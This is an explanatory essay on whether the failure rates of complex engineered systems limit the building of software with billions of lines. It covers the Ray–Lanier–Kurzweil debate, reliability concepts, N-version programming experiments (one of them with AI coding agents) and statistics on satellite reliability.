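# Failure rates of very complex engineered systems, and whether they rule out software with billions of lines of code

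## The argument from failure rates and the terms needed to test it

The argument from failure rates holds that the most complicated things people build already break down so often that people may be unable to build far more complicated ones, including computer programs with hundreds of millions or billions of lines. The argument comes from a debate at the turn of the 21st century over whether machines would soon match human intelligence, as the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil had predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Two of his critics, the biologist Thomas Ray and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, replied that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody would have to supply the software, and the software written so far was not encouraging. Kurzweil responded to both critics.

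### Ray's argument

Ray's argument about failure takes up only a few short paragraphs of *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, an essay in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). The rest of the essay is chiefly about why nobody could copy a brain into silicon. The argument begins by distinguishing computing power from computing performance. Kurzweil had extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, to predict that in about 2020 a single machine could perform as many computations per second as he estimated for a human brain. Ray accepts that machines will probably reach that level someday. But he points out that raw power has to be properly organised before it amounts to intelligence, and that the organisation of software does not advance with Moore's law.

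He also writes that computing power grows because manufacturers pack more components more densely onto each chip, not because chip designs become exponentially more complex. A memory chip with a billion cells, for instance, largely repeats one small design a billion times. Progress in hardware therefore doesn't prove that designers can cope with exponentially growing complexity.

Ray writes that the most complex human creations, though far simpler than living organisms, "are showing alarming failure rates". He lists orbiting satellites and telescopes, space shuttles, interplanetary probes, Intel's Pentium chip and computer operating systems, but gives no figures for any of them. He thinks they are all close to the limit of what people can successfully design and make "through conventional approaches".

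Ray writes that the largest software of his day, in operating systems and telecommunications control, already contained tens of millions of lines of code. He doubts that human artefacts can grow in complexity by another factor of ten, a hundred, or more, in step with computing power. For software, that would mean hundreds of millions of lines, and then billions. He writes that "at present it seems unlikely" that people can produce and manage such programs, and that there is no evidence they will ever be able to design and build intelligent software. Ray never claims that this is impossible. He also limits his doubt with the word "conventional", and goes on to propose that programs might evolve without a designer.

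The passage runs together four claims that need separate tests:

1. The most complex artefacts fail alarmingly often.
2. They do so because their complexity is outrunning conventional design.
3. People are therefore unlikely to build and manage software of a billion lines.
4. Intelligent software would have to be that large, and people would have to design it in the conventional way.

The last of these is the easiest to miss. Ray uses the words "in fact" to move from billions of lines of code to intelligent software, but never argues that intelligent software requires that much code.

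Each claim needs different evidence. Failure records can show how often systems fail, but not, by themselves, why. A satellite may fail because of radiation or a bad weld, even if its designers could manage its complexity. To test whether a billion lines of code are manageable, one can look for software of that size and examine what it takes to keep it working. If intelligence needs much less code, or comes from something other than code that people write, Ray could be right about satellites, chips and operating systems without having shown anything about intelligent machines.

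### Lanier's ceiling

Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) had made a related complaint about software alone. Lanier calls the problem brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A wooden beam with a knot in it sags a little, whereas one wrong character can stop a program. Lanier writes that getting computers to do complex, specific work "in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches, is essentially impossible", and that people can only approximate it, at great expense. Because of the word "modifiable", the claim doesn't cover a program that nobody ever changes.

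Lanier gives several reasons why size makes software worse. Old code that nobody dares remove comes to dominate a large program, and pieces that different people wrote for different purposes turn out to be subtly incompatible. Programmers in a hurry choose shortcuts that leave more work for their successors. For many tasks, doubling the amount of data also more than doubles the work. Lanier gives the example of indexing the files on his laptop, which had taken about an hour ten years earlier but now ran overnight on a much faster laptop with a much larger disk.

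Lanier asks, but does not quite answer, whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. He says that if the predictions of Kurzweil and his allies have any merit, no question matters more to the future of mankind. He claims "at least some metaphorical support" from biology for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic. Species, if one thinks of them as programs, also change very slowly, and any layer of a system that can change fast seems unable to change much.

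By January 2003, Lanier had predicted that without a different way of creating software, nobody would write programs "bigger than about 10 million lines of code", however fast processors become. Sky Lemon (2003) quotes the prediction in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, a notice on the technology forum Slashdot. But *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, a Workbench blog post on the same theme, gives his limit as 30 million. In Edge's *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, a researcher who works on biological complexity also gives 10 million lines as the size of the biggest programs anyone can build, and puts a brain, a creature or an ecosystem at the equivalent of 10 billion.

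Lanier's alternative was what he called phenotropic software. Lewis's 2018 review of the idea, *Phenotropic Programming?*, explains it through Lanier's own example, in which one team has simulated a heart and another a lung. Ordinarily the two teams would agree on a protocol, a fixed code by which the heart program signals each beat. Lanier would have the lung program infer the beat from the movement of fluid and tissue, as an instrument would, so that a small mismatch causes a small error rather than a crash. He thought the matter urgent because engineers have to analyse and manage software explicitly, and in his view their ability to do so had already reached its "complexity ceiling". Fifteen years after the proposal, Lewis found that it had a modest following. One group used it to let an energy-management system recognise an oven by its pattern of energy consumption, without a message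 from the oven.

Ray's essay is hard to reconcile with Lanier's forecast. Ray says the operating systems of his day had tens of millions of lines, so by his count programmers had passed the ten-million mark before Lanier made his forecast. Several codebases have since gone far beyond either man's figures. Either the forecast was wrong when Lanier made it or he was counting something else.

### Kurzweil's replies

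Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier in *One Half of an Argument*, published on the website Edge. He declined to defend all software, but denied that complex software is necessarily brittle. He cited the software that controlled a growing share of aircraft landings and the software that monitored patients in critical care, and said that both had very few breakdowns, if any. He knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, and noted that the same was not true of human pilots.

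Kurzweil also thought that Lanier suffered from what a colleague of Kurzweil's called "engineer's pessimism", in which an engineer absorbed in today's difficulties underrates what steady exponential progress will do to them. He estimated that software productivity doubles about every six years, while the processing power a given sum buys doubles about every year. He therefore granted that software lags behind hardware, but insisted that it also grows exponentially. He argued that emulating a brain does not require software to become dramatically more complex or more brittle. In his own field, pattern recognition, programmers set up self-organising methods such as neural networks, whose behaviour they do not specify line by line and often cannot predict. He also pointed to the genome, which specifies a brain in less data than a word processor occupies.

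In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil quotes Ray's passage and answers it under the heading "The Criticism from Failure Rates". He asks which alarming failure rates Ray means. Sophisticated computerised systems, he writes, routinely fly and land aircraft and monitor intensive-care patients, yet "almost never malfunction", and where failure rates are alarming, the cause is more often human error. He says the problems with Intel's chips were "extremely subtle" and had almost no repercussions, and that Intel soon fixed them. He argues that emulating human intelligence will not take "billions of lines of code", because self-organising methods spare designers unmanageable complexity. He adds that imperfection is inherent in any complex process, including human intelligence.

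Kurzweil's examples of aircraft and intensive-care monitors count against Ray's claim that complex systems fail alarmingly often, and his remark about lines of code counts against Ray's assumption about what intelligence requires. Kurzweil does not separately address satellites, shuttles, probes and operating systems, which make up most of Ray's list.

### Faults, failures and rates

Between them, the three men use the words failure, crash, malfunction, breakdown, problem and imperfection without defining any of them. Engineers need more precise terms, all of which can be illustrated with an imaginary hospital drip pump. The pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate and is controlled by a small program.

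A *fault* is a flaw in a system, whether or not it ever causes trouble. A fault in software is called a bug, and a published fault in a processor is called an erratum. Suppose the pump's program uses a four-digit counter to track the minutes since a nurse switched the pump on. After 9,999 minutes, a little under seven days, the counter goes back to zero and the pump stops. The counter's limit is a fault that the pump has from the day it leaves the factory.

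A *failure* is an occasion when a system does not deliver the service it should. The pump fails if a nurse leaves it running for eight days, because its counter makes it stop on the seventh. It will never fail for this reason on a ward where every treatment ends within three days.

The counter is also a *design fault*, which is present in every copy because the design is wrong. A worn motor in a single pump is a *random fault*, which comes from wear, manufacture or environment. Ray's conclusion is about what people can design, so only failures caused by design faults support it directly, and his list does not separate them from other failures.

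A *failure rate* is a number of failures per unit of time or use. Let the hospital own 500 of these pumps, and let each run for 4,000 hours a year, in treatments that last 50 hours on average. During one year four patients need the pump for more than a week, and four pumps stop. The hospital can report those four stoppages in several ways, all of them correct:

| What the hospital counts against | Failure rate |
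|---|---|
| 500 pumps | 8 per 1,000 pumps a year |
| 2 million hours of running | 2 per million hours |
| 40,000 treatments | 1 in 10,000 treatments |
| 4 treatments of more than seven days | 4 out of 4 |

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Counting only failures caused by the counter, the pump's reliability is 1 over a three-day treatment and 0 over an eight-day treatment. Averaged over all of that year's treatments, it is 0.9999, even though the pump failed during the treatment of four patients.

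*Fault density* is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. If the pump's program has 10,000 lines and its makers know of five faults, the density is 0.5. Only known faults count, so the density can rise when testers look harder. Unlike failure rate, fault density does not depend on how often the faulty lines run. For example, one of the five faults might be a misspelt word on a screen that only the repairman sees.

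A *line of code* is one line of program text, and counts vary with what the counter includes. The pump's 10,000 lines might become 14,000 with blank lines and the programmers' comments. If the pump also runs on a bought-in operating system of 200,000 lines, a salesman could truthfully report more than twenty times as many lines as the programmer would. One reader who commented on Sky Lemon's notice pointed out that linking two programs of ten million lines each produces a program of twenty million. Another observed that many applications already exceeded ten million lines if one counted the operating system, database and graphics tools beneath them, but that nobody had to think about all those lines together because other people looked after the lower layers. Lanier's forecast therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as one program.

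*Conventional design*, finally, means that people specify, write and check each distinct part of a system. For the pump, an engineer specified that it should run until a nurse stops it, a programmer wrote the counter, and a tester left the pump on for three days and saw nothing wrong. The fault got through because none of them had thought about the pump running into a seventh day. Ray's worry is in effect that as systems grow, people have to think of more and more such cases. The alternatives are to evolve or train a system, letting a procedure adjust it until it performs well, so that no person writes out each part of what it does.

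### What "alarming" requires

These terms help explain why Ray and Kurzweil could disagree so completely about the same technology. Ray's "alarming failure rates" and Kurzweil's "almost never malfunction" both sound like measurements, but neither man says what he has counted or what he has divided it by. Kurzweil could cite the drip pump's one failure in 10,000 treatments, and Ray could reply that the pump fails every time a doctor sets it to run for eight days.

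Counting failures takes as much care as choosing the denominator. Suppose a nurse means to enter a dose of 10.0, types 100, and the pump accepts it. Kurzweil would presumably call this human error. An engineer might count it as a pump failure, because the pump should have flagged a tenfold dose. Much of the disagreement over whether complex systems or their operators are to blame is about how to classify such events, and a failure rate that doesn't specify this could be far too high or far too low.

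Even when a failure rate is properly stated, whether it is alarming depends on the harm a failure does and how often the alternative fails. One stoppage in 10,000 treatments may be tolerable when a drip delivers a salt solution and intolerable when it delivers a drug that keeps a heart beating. The same rate would be an improvement on a ward where nurses had previously regulated the drip by hand and got it wrong once in 1,000 treatments. Kurzweil makes this kind of comparison between landing software and human pilots. Ray makes none, so a reader cannot tell whether the satellites and operating systems he mentions fail more often than earlier ones did, more often than simpler machines do, or only more often than their owners want.

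A high failure rate supports Ray's claim about the cause, that complexity is outrunning design, only if simpler systems doing similar work in similar conditions fail less. Suppose the pump's makers release a new model with 40,000 lines of code, four times as many as the old one. The fault density is the same, so the new model has twenty known faults instead of five. But the makers have corrected the counter, and the new model stops once per million hours, where the old one stopped twice. That record would count against Ray's claim, and nobody could have predicted it from the number of lines or faults.

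## How failure probability grows with the number of parts

A simple argument for expecting complicated machines to fail more often is that, if a machine needs all its parts, every extra part is one more thing that can stop it. The drip pump's new model stopped less often than the old one despite having four times as much code, but the pump is invented, so it isn't evidence about complicated machines in general.

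### The series rule

Suppose a machine works only if all *n* of its parts work, and the parts fail independently, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails. If each part works with probability *p*, two parts both work with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole machine works with probability *p*ⁿ, which is called the series rule. If each part works 999 times in 1,000, a machine with 100 parts works about 90 percent of the time, one with 1,000 parts about 37 percent, and one with 5,000 parts less than 1 percent.

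A designer can also use the rule to work out how reliable each part must be. For the whole machine to work 99 percent of the time, the failure probabilities of its parts can add up to only about 0.01. That allows each part a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, if the machine has a million necessary parts, and about 10⁻¹¹ if it has a billion. A billion-part machine built from parts that were good enough for the million-part machine would work roughly once in 22,000 attempts.

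Ray does not use this argument, but it is the best one for his view that growing complexity must sooner or later defeat designers. However, a billion lines of code cannot simply be treated as a billion parts, because a line of code does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are there from the start, and that chance comes in only through the inputs it receives from the outside world. They therefore apply the rule to inputs. If a program fails on any one input with probability *p*, it fails at least once in *n* inputs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, *p* must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.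 The formula does not include the number of lines, so a longer program fails more often only if its length makes it more likely to mishandle an input.

### Spares and voting

Engineers can avoid the series rule by designing the machine so that it doesn't need every part. In two-out-of-three voting, three copies of a part do the same job, and a voter follows the majority of their outputs. The trio fails only if at least two copies fail. Suppose each copy fails independently with probability *q*. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability *q*²(1 − *q*), and all three fail with probability *q*³, so the trio fails with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, about one thirty-fourth of the failure probability of a single part.

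Suppose a machine has a million necessary parts, each with a failure probability of one in 100,000. On average ten of them will fail, so the machine will almost never work. If the designer replaces each part with a trio, each trio fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the machine fails about three times in 10,000 (ignoring failures of the voters, which are themselves necessary parts). The machine is now far more reliable, even though it has more than three times as many parts.

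All this depends on independence. Suppose that one failure in ten is a common-cause failure, the result of something that strikes all the copies at once, such as a power cut. With *q* = 0.01, all three copies then fail together with probability 0.001. The voter still masks most of the other failures, which add only about 0.00024. More copies hardly help:

| Arrangement | Failure probability if all failures are independent | Failure probability if one in ten is common-cause |
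|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Adding more copies cannot bring the total below 0.001. In the million-part machine, the same share of common-cause failures would raise each trio's failure probability to about one in a million, so the machine would fail more often than it worked.

Copies protect well against random faults, because wear in one pump does not cause wear in another. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that hardware parts fail independently if they are in separate cabinets with separate power supplies and proper shielding. But for design faults the common-cause share is 100%, because every copy has the same design. If a nurse starts three of the old drip pumps together, all three stop on the seventh day and the voter has no working pump to follow.

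### Do different programmers make different mistakes?

One remedy is to have different people design each copy. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to one another, and a voter compares the results. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg. The railway's lights turned red if the two programs produced different results.

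Voting among several programs was expected to make systems much more reliable. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three programs once a second for an hour, where each program fails on one execution in a million. If the programs fail independently, the probability that the voted system fails during that hour is about one in a hundred million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

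In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using fifteen conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle. The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from a thoroughly tested reference program's.

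Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Joint failures occurred between programs from different universities, so the students' common teachers cannot explain them. About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some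 parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after publishing their first results. The critics, as Knight and Leveson quote them, objected that the students in the experiment had followed no disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

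Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares only the programs' outputs, and that two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The critics cited one whose 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also found that failures were not independent. According to that group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the value of redundancy depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

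Knight and Leveson had data on independence, while their critics had a conjecture about what stricter methods would achieve. But Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. With their own programs, voting in groups of three cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about seventeen, though full independence would have cut it several hundredfold.

For decades, the cost of writing everything several times confined the method mostly to safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes the recent revival of interest to language models that write code cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the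 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake: they computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the language did not eliminate these shared failures.

Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Those figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, 10,296 of the trios contained at least two of these programs and could not have failed. One very bad program also accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and almost any two other programs would outvote it.

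### Why counting faults does not give the failure rate

Knight and Leveson's programs also show that a program with more faults does not necessarily fail more often. One program with seven faults failed 883 times in a million tests, while another with three faults failed 9,656 times. Among the seven programs with a single fault each, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 554. A program's failure rate depends on how often its inputs reach the faulty code and make it produce a wrong result.

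Large commercial software shows the same pattern. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) summarises Ed Adams's 1984 study at IBM. About 2 percent of the faults caused most of the failures Adams observed, and a third of all faults effectively never caused one. So even if a billion-line program contains a vast number of faults, its failures may come from very few of them. Removing the others could even do harm, because according to Hatton about one correction in seven is itself faulty.

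*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes errors that appear only after release, each of them improbable but together often producing a significant failure rate. Ten thousand faults that each cause one failure in 10,000 years of running will together cause about one failure a year. Failures also increase with the number of copies in use. A fault that appears once in 1,000 years on one machine will appear about 1,000 times a year across a million machines, or about three times a day, even though each owner may reasonably call the program reliable.

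### What testing can establish

If the failure rate can't be determined from the number of lines or faults, the obvious alternative is to run the program and count its failures. This works well for moderate failure rates but hardly at all for very low ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires critical failures in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which according to Knight and Leveson means in practice no more than one in 10⁹ hours. At that rate, one copy running continuously would fail about once every 114,000 years on average.

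Butler and Finelli use a stricter example, which allows a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing to that standard would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. They add that testing more than ten copies is usually too expensive, and that someone also has to establish the right answer for each test.

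A manufacturer also cannot show that software meets the flight requirement by extrapolating from faults already corrected. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

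N-version programming has the same problem. Suppose each of several versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would happen about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a tester could watch for a century and probably not see one. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that its programs failed together too often, but no experiment can show that programs fail together rarely enough for an airliner.

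The limit is less severe for systems that get few inputs. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify for critical systems "relatively modest".

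Butler and Finelli show that testing alone can't establish that new software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, but software could still be that reliable. A program with no faults never fails, even if no one can prove that it has none. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs passed all million tests, and some of the six may have been perfect, but the tests support only the claim that each fails on fewer than about three cases in a million (with 95 percent confidence). So the difficulty of demonstrating reliability is no evidence for Ray's claim that complex systems fail alarmingly often. However, Kurzweil would need a very long operating record to back up "almost never malfunction" with the kind of figure a regulator wants.

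### When parts affect one another

The series rule treats parts as separate, but two parts can each work as designed and still fail in combination. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 parts make about 500,000 pairs and 2,000 parts make about two million. The opportunities for failure grow with the square of the number of parts if every pair might interact badly, but only in proportion to the number of parts if each part interacts with just ten others.

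Coupling, or how much a change or failure in one part affects others, can therefore matter more than size. *A Complex Systems Perspective of Risk Mitigation and Modeling* (Nilchiani and Pugliese, 2016) discusses a measure of complexity based on coupling alone, which is the share of a system's components whose behaviour depends mainly on other components. By this measure, a system of a million loosely coupled parts can be less complex than one of a hundred tightly coupled parts.

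Coupling can be useful. Nilchiani and Pugliese give the example of a dog that controls a herd of cattle by driving the animals close together so that they move as one. They also report that several researchers have seen a strong correlation between complexity and failure. But they say the field lacks comprehensive research on how a design's level of complexity relates to its failures, a relationship Ray takes for granted.

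Coupling does harm partly by hiding the original fault. Hatton describes an Air France Airbus A320 that had trouble lowering its landing gear in August 1988. The cockpit display reported problems with the pitch trim, the right main landing gear, a flight-control computer, the spoilers, a hydraulic circuit and an air data system, and finally smoke in a lavatory where there was no fire. The crew flew past the control tower three times so the controllers could look at the wheels. At least one more incident followed that November, and a fix took another nine months. Hatton thinks such cascades are becoming common as systems grow larger and more tightly coupled. A longer chain between a fault and the failure people notice makes the fault harder to find, and a fault that nobody finds will cause the same failure again.

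Complexity should therefore raise failure rates when a system needs its added parts to work and those parts are no more reliable than the old ones. It should also raise them when backup parts share a design, or when the connections between parts multiply faster than people can check them. In software, the new code must also run often enough, on varied enough inputs, for its faults to matter. A larger system does not necessarily meet any of these conditions. For example, a program can gain millions of lines of code for features that few people use and fail no more often for most users.

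## Satellites, space shuttles and probes, compared with airliners

Satellites come first on Ray's list of complex things that fail alarmingly often, and their failures are unusually well documented. One commercial database, SpaceTrak, covers more than 6,400 spacecraft launched since 1957. But calculating reliability from such records takes some care, because most satellites have not failed. Many are still working when the data collection ends, and owners have switched off others before they failed.

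### Estimating reliability when most satellites still work

Suppose an engineer follows ten satellites. One fails at the age of one year, so nine-tenths survive past that age. Three others still work but were launched only two years ago, so nobody knows whether they will reach three. The next failure happens at the age of three, among the six satellites still under observation, so five-sixths of those survive it. The estimated reliability at three years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 0.75. Counting two failures in ten would give 0.80, which assumes that the three newer satellites have already lasted three years. Leaving them out would give 0.71 and ignore the two years they have survived.

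This method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It estimates the reliability at age *t* by multiplying together the values of (*n* − 1)/*n* for every failure up to that age, where *n* is the number of satellites under observation just before the failure. Hiriart, Castet and colleagues (2009) use it in *Comparative Reliability of GEO, LEO, and MEO Satellites* to draw a curve that steps down at each failure.

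They then fit a smooth curve to the steps, usually the Weibull distribution, R(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/θ)^β], where θ sets the time scale and β sets the shape. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, because badly made satellites fail early and leave the sound ones. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, the rate rises as parts wear out. Satellites can show both early failures and wear, so the researchers also fit a weighted mixture of two Weibull curves, one for each.

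### How often satellites fail

Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, studied 1,584 satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Ray's essay dates from the middle of that period. Their group at the Georgia Institute of Technology then analysed the satellites by orbit and by mass. In both analyses, a failure means a fault that ended the satellite's working life, so a satellite that lost half its transmitters and carried on would count as a success. Both also leave out satellites that never reached orbit because the rocket failed.

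Of the 1,488 satellites that Hiriart and colleagues studied, 94 failed, or about one in sixteen. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, had a reliability of 98.7 percent after one year, 96.8 percent after seven and 92.5 percent after twelve. Those in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, had a reliability of 97 percent after one year and about 95 percent after six. Makers typically design geosynchronous satellites to last a decade or more, and low-orbit ones often to last less than five years. So most satellites of Ray's time outlived their intended working lives, even though nobody could visit them for repairs.

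Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have published contradictory findings on whether satellites have become more reliable. Grile and Bettinger (2023), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020*, found that reliability had generally increased over those thirty years. But Grile, Bettinger and Schubert Kabban (2025), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020*, found that satellites launched in 2011–2020 had the worst record of the three decades, with many early or failed re-entries. The later article uses more elaborate statistics and probably deserves more weight. But since both analyses cover the same launch years, the direction of the trend must depend heavily on method or on what counts as a failure.

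Neither result shows that satellites were getting worse when Ray wrote. If they did get worse, the worst decade began about nine years after his essay. Small, cheap satellites became much more common in the 2010s, which can lower average reliability even if no type of satellite gets worse.

*Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers* (Norris, Bettinger and Grile, 2025) reports that 1.98 percent of 809 satellites launched by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea since 1965 have failed. This percentage makes no allowance for satellites too young to have failed, so it can't be compared directly with the Georgia Tech figures. The failure rate fell as the satellites aged for four of the countries, and the results for Israel were inconclusive. Rockets failed much more often than the satellites they carried, with 51 failures in 538 launches.

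### Do bigger satellites fail more?

If complexity were the main cause of failure, simpler satellites should last longer. Space engineers have argued for decades about whether they do. Some apply the series rule and assume that heavier satellites have more necessary parts, so a small satellite should be more reliable than a large one built from parts of the same quality. Others answer that a larger satellite has room for spares.

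Dubos, Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Satellites by Mass Category*, tested this with 1,444 satellites, using launch mass as a rough measure of size and complexity:

| Launch mass | Number of satellites | Reliability after six months | Reliability after twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kg | 415 | 96.8% | 91% |
| 500 to 2,500 kg | 554 | 98.7% | 94% |
| Over 2,500 kg | 475 | 98.3% | 87% |

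The smallest satellites had the lowest reliability for the first nine years, and the largest had the lowest after that. The single Weibull curve that best fits the small satellites has a shape parameter (β) of 0.32, which means a failure rate at one month more than five times the rate at one year. Among satellites that survived their first six months, small and large ones failed at almost the same rate until about the eighth year, when the large ones began to wear out.

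The early failures of small satellites are evidence against the series rule, or at least against the assumption that satellites differ only in size. Dubos and colleagues suggest that small satellites have smaller budgets for testing and use more ordinary commercial parts. They also have less room for spares, so one broken part is more likely to end the mission. The late failures fit the series rule better, since a large satellite has more parts to wear out. But worn parts are random faults, so they don't show that the design had become too complex for its designers to manage.

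Dubos and colleagues left the Iridium communication satellites out of the table because their frequent failures would have distorted the middle row. These satellites weighed 657 kilograms each and shared one design, and most of their failures came from the system that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. This looks like the kind of design fault that Ray's argument depends on, although the other satellites of similar mass had the best record in the table.

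CubeSats are stronger evidence that simple spacecraft can fail often. A CubeSat is made of one or more ten-centimetre cubes, and many of the builders are students. Bouwmeester, Menicucci and Gill (2022), in *Improving CubeSat reliability*, used a database of 178 CubeSats launched up to the end of 2014, of which 71 had failed, many of them early. They cite an earlier study of the first 100 CubeSats, which found that no one ever received a radio signal from a third of the failed missions.

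Lack of testing explains much of this. Bouwmeester and colleagues describe interviews with American CubeSat builders in which 19 of 27 anomalies seemed avoidable with more ground testing. Their own university, Delft, had tried spare equipment instead. The Delft team ran out of time to finish a backup system on one satellite, and on the next had little time to test the electronics that switched between main and backup units. In the researchers' simulations, better testing improved reliability more than duplicating every subsystem did. The success rate of CubeSats rose from about 30 percent in 2005 to about 75 percent in 2018.

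*Statistical analysis and modelling of small satellite reliability*, by Xu, Brito and colleagues, also finds that the lightest satellites fail earliest, in a sample of 4,567 that weighed up to 500 kilograms. It estimates reliability after two months at 75 percent for satellites under one kilogram, 92 percent for those under ten, and 99 percent for those under a hundred. However, the paper gives identical goodness-of-fit figures for two different ways of grouping the satellites, so at least one set is wrong, and the percentages are weak evidence.

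Students with little money and the builders of a five-tonne communications satellite differ in much more than the complexity of what they build, so comparing them can't prove that complexity is harmless. The comparison does show that experience, money and testing can matter more than complexity, and a fair test of complexity's effect would have to allow for them.

### Bearden's complexity index

In 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space, tried to do that. NASA then had a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", which meant launching many small missions instead of a few large ones. Bearden wanted to know when a mission was developed too quickly and too cheaply for its goals.

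*Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, by Smart, Fryer and Born, describes his method. He took more than 40 American missions launched in the 1990s and ranked the spacecraft on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate. A spacecraft with more power than 70 percent of the others scored about 0.7 for power. The average of its 21 scores was its complexity index, from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex. He then plotted the index against cost and development time, and marked which missions had failed or suffered damage.

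More complex spacecraft cost more and took longer to build, and Bearden concluded that they were also more likely to fail. On his curves, raising the complexity index from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplied the typical cost by nearly five and the development time by about 1.6. A mission well below either curve had less money or time than was usual for its complexity.

Smart and colleagues worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where small missions had gone better. They tried to reproduce Bearden's analysis with 14 characteristics instead of 21, because some of his nearly duplicated each other. For example, he had scored electrical power at the beginning and the end of a satellite's life. They also had no data for two of his missions. The complexity index accounted for 66 percent of the variation in cost, compared with 80 percent in Bearden's study, but only 7 percent of the variation in development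 time, compared with 46 percent. Only half the failed missions had cost less or taken less time than average for their complexity, which is about what would be expected by chance.

The Goddard team also found that launch mass alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in Bearden's index, so the index may measure little more than size. Half his missions were not NASA's, and a few were small satellites designed to last only hours or days. When the team removed the non-NASA missions from an approximate copy of his cost chart, the fit fell from 78 percent to 51 percent. An index so sensitive to the choice of spacecraft and characteristics is weak evidence that complexity causes failure.

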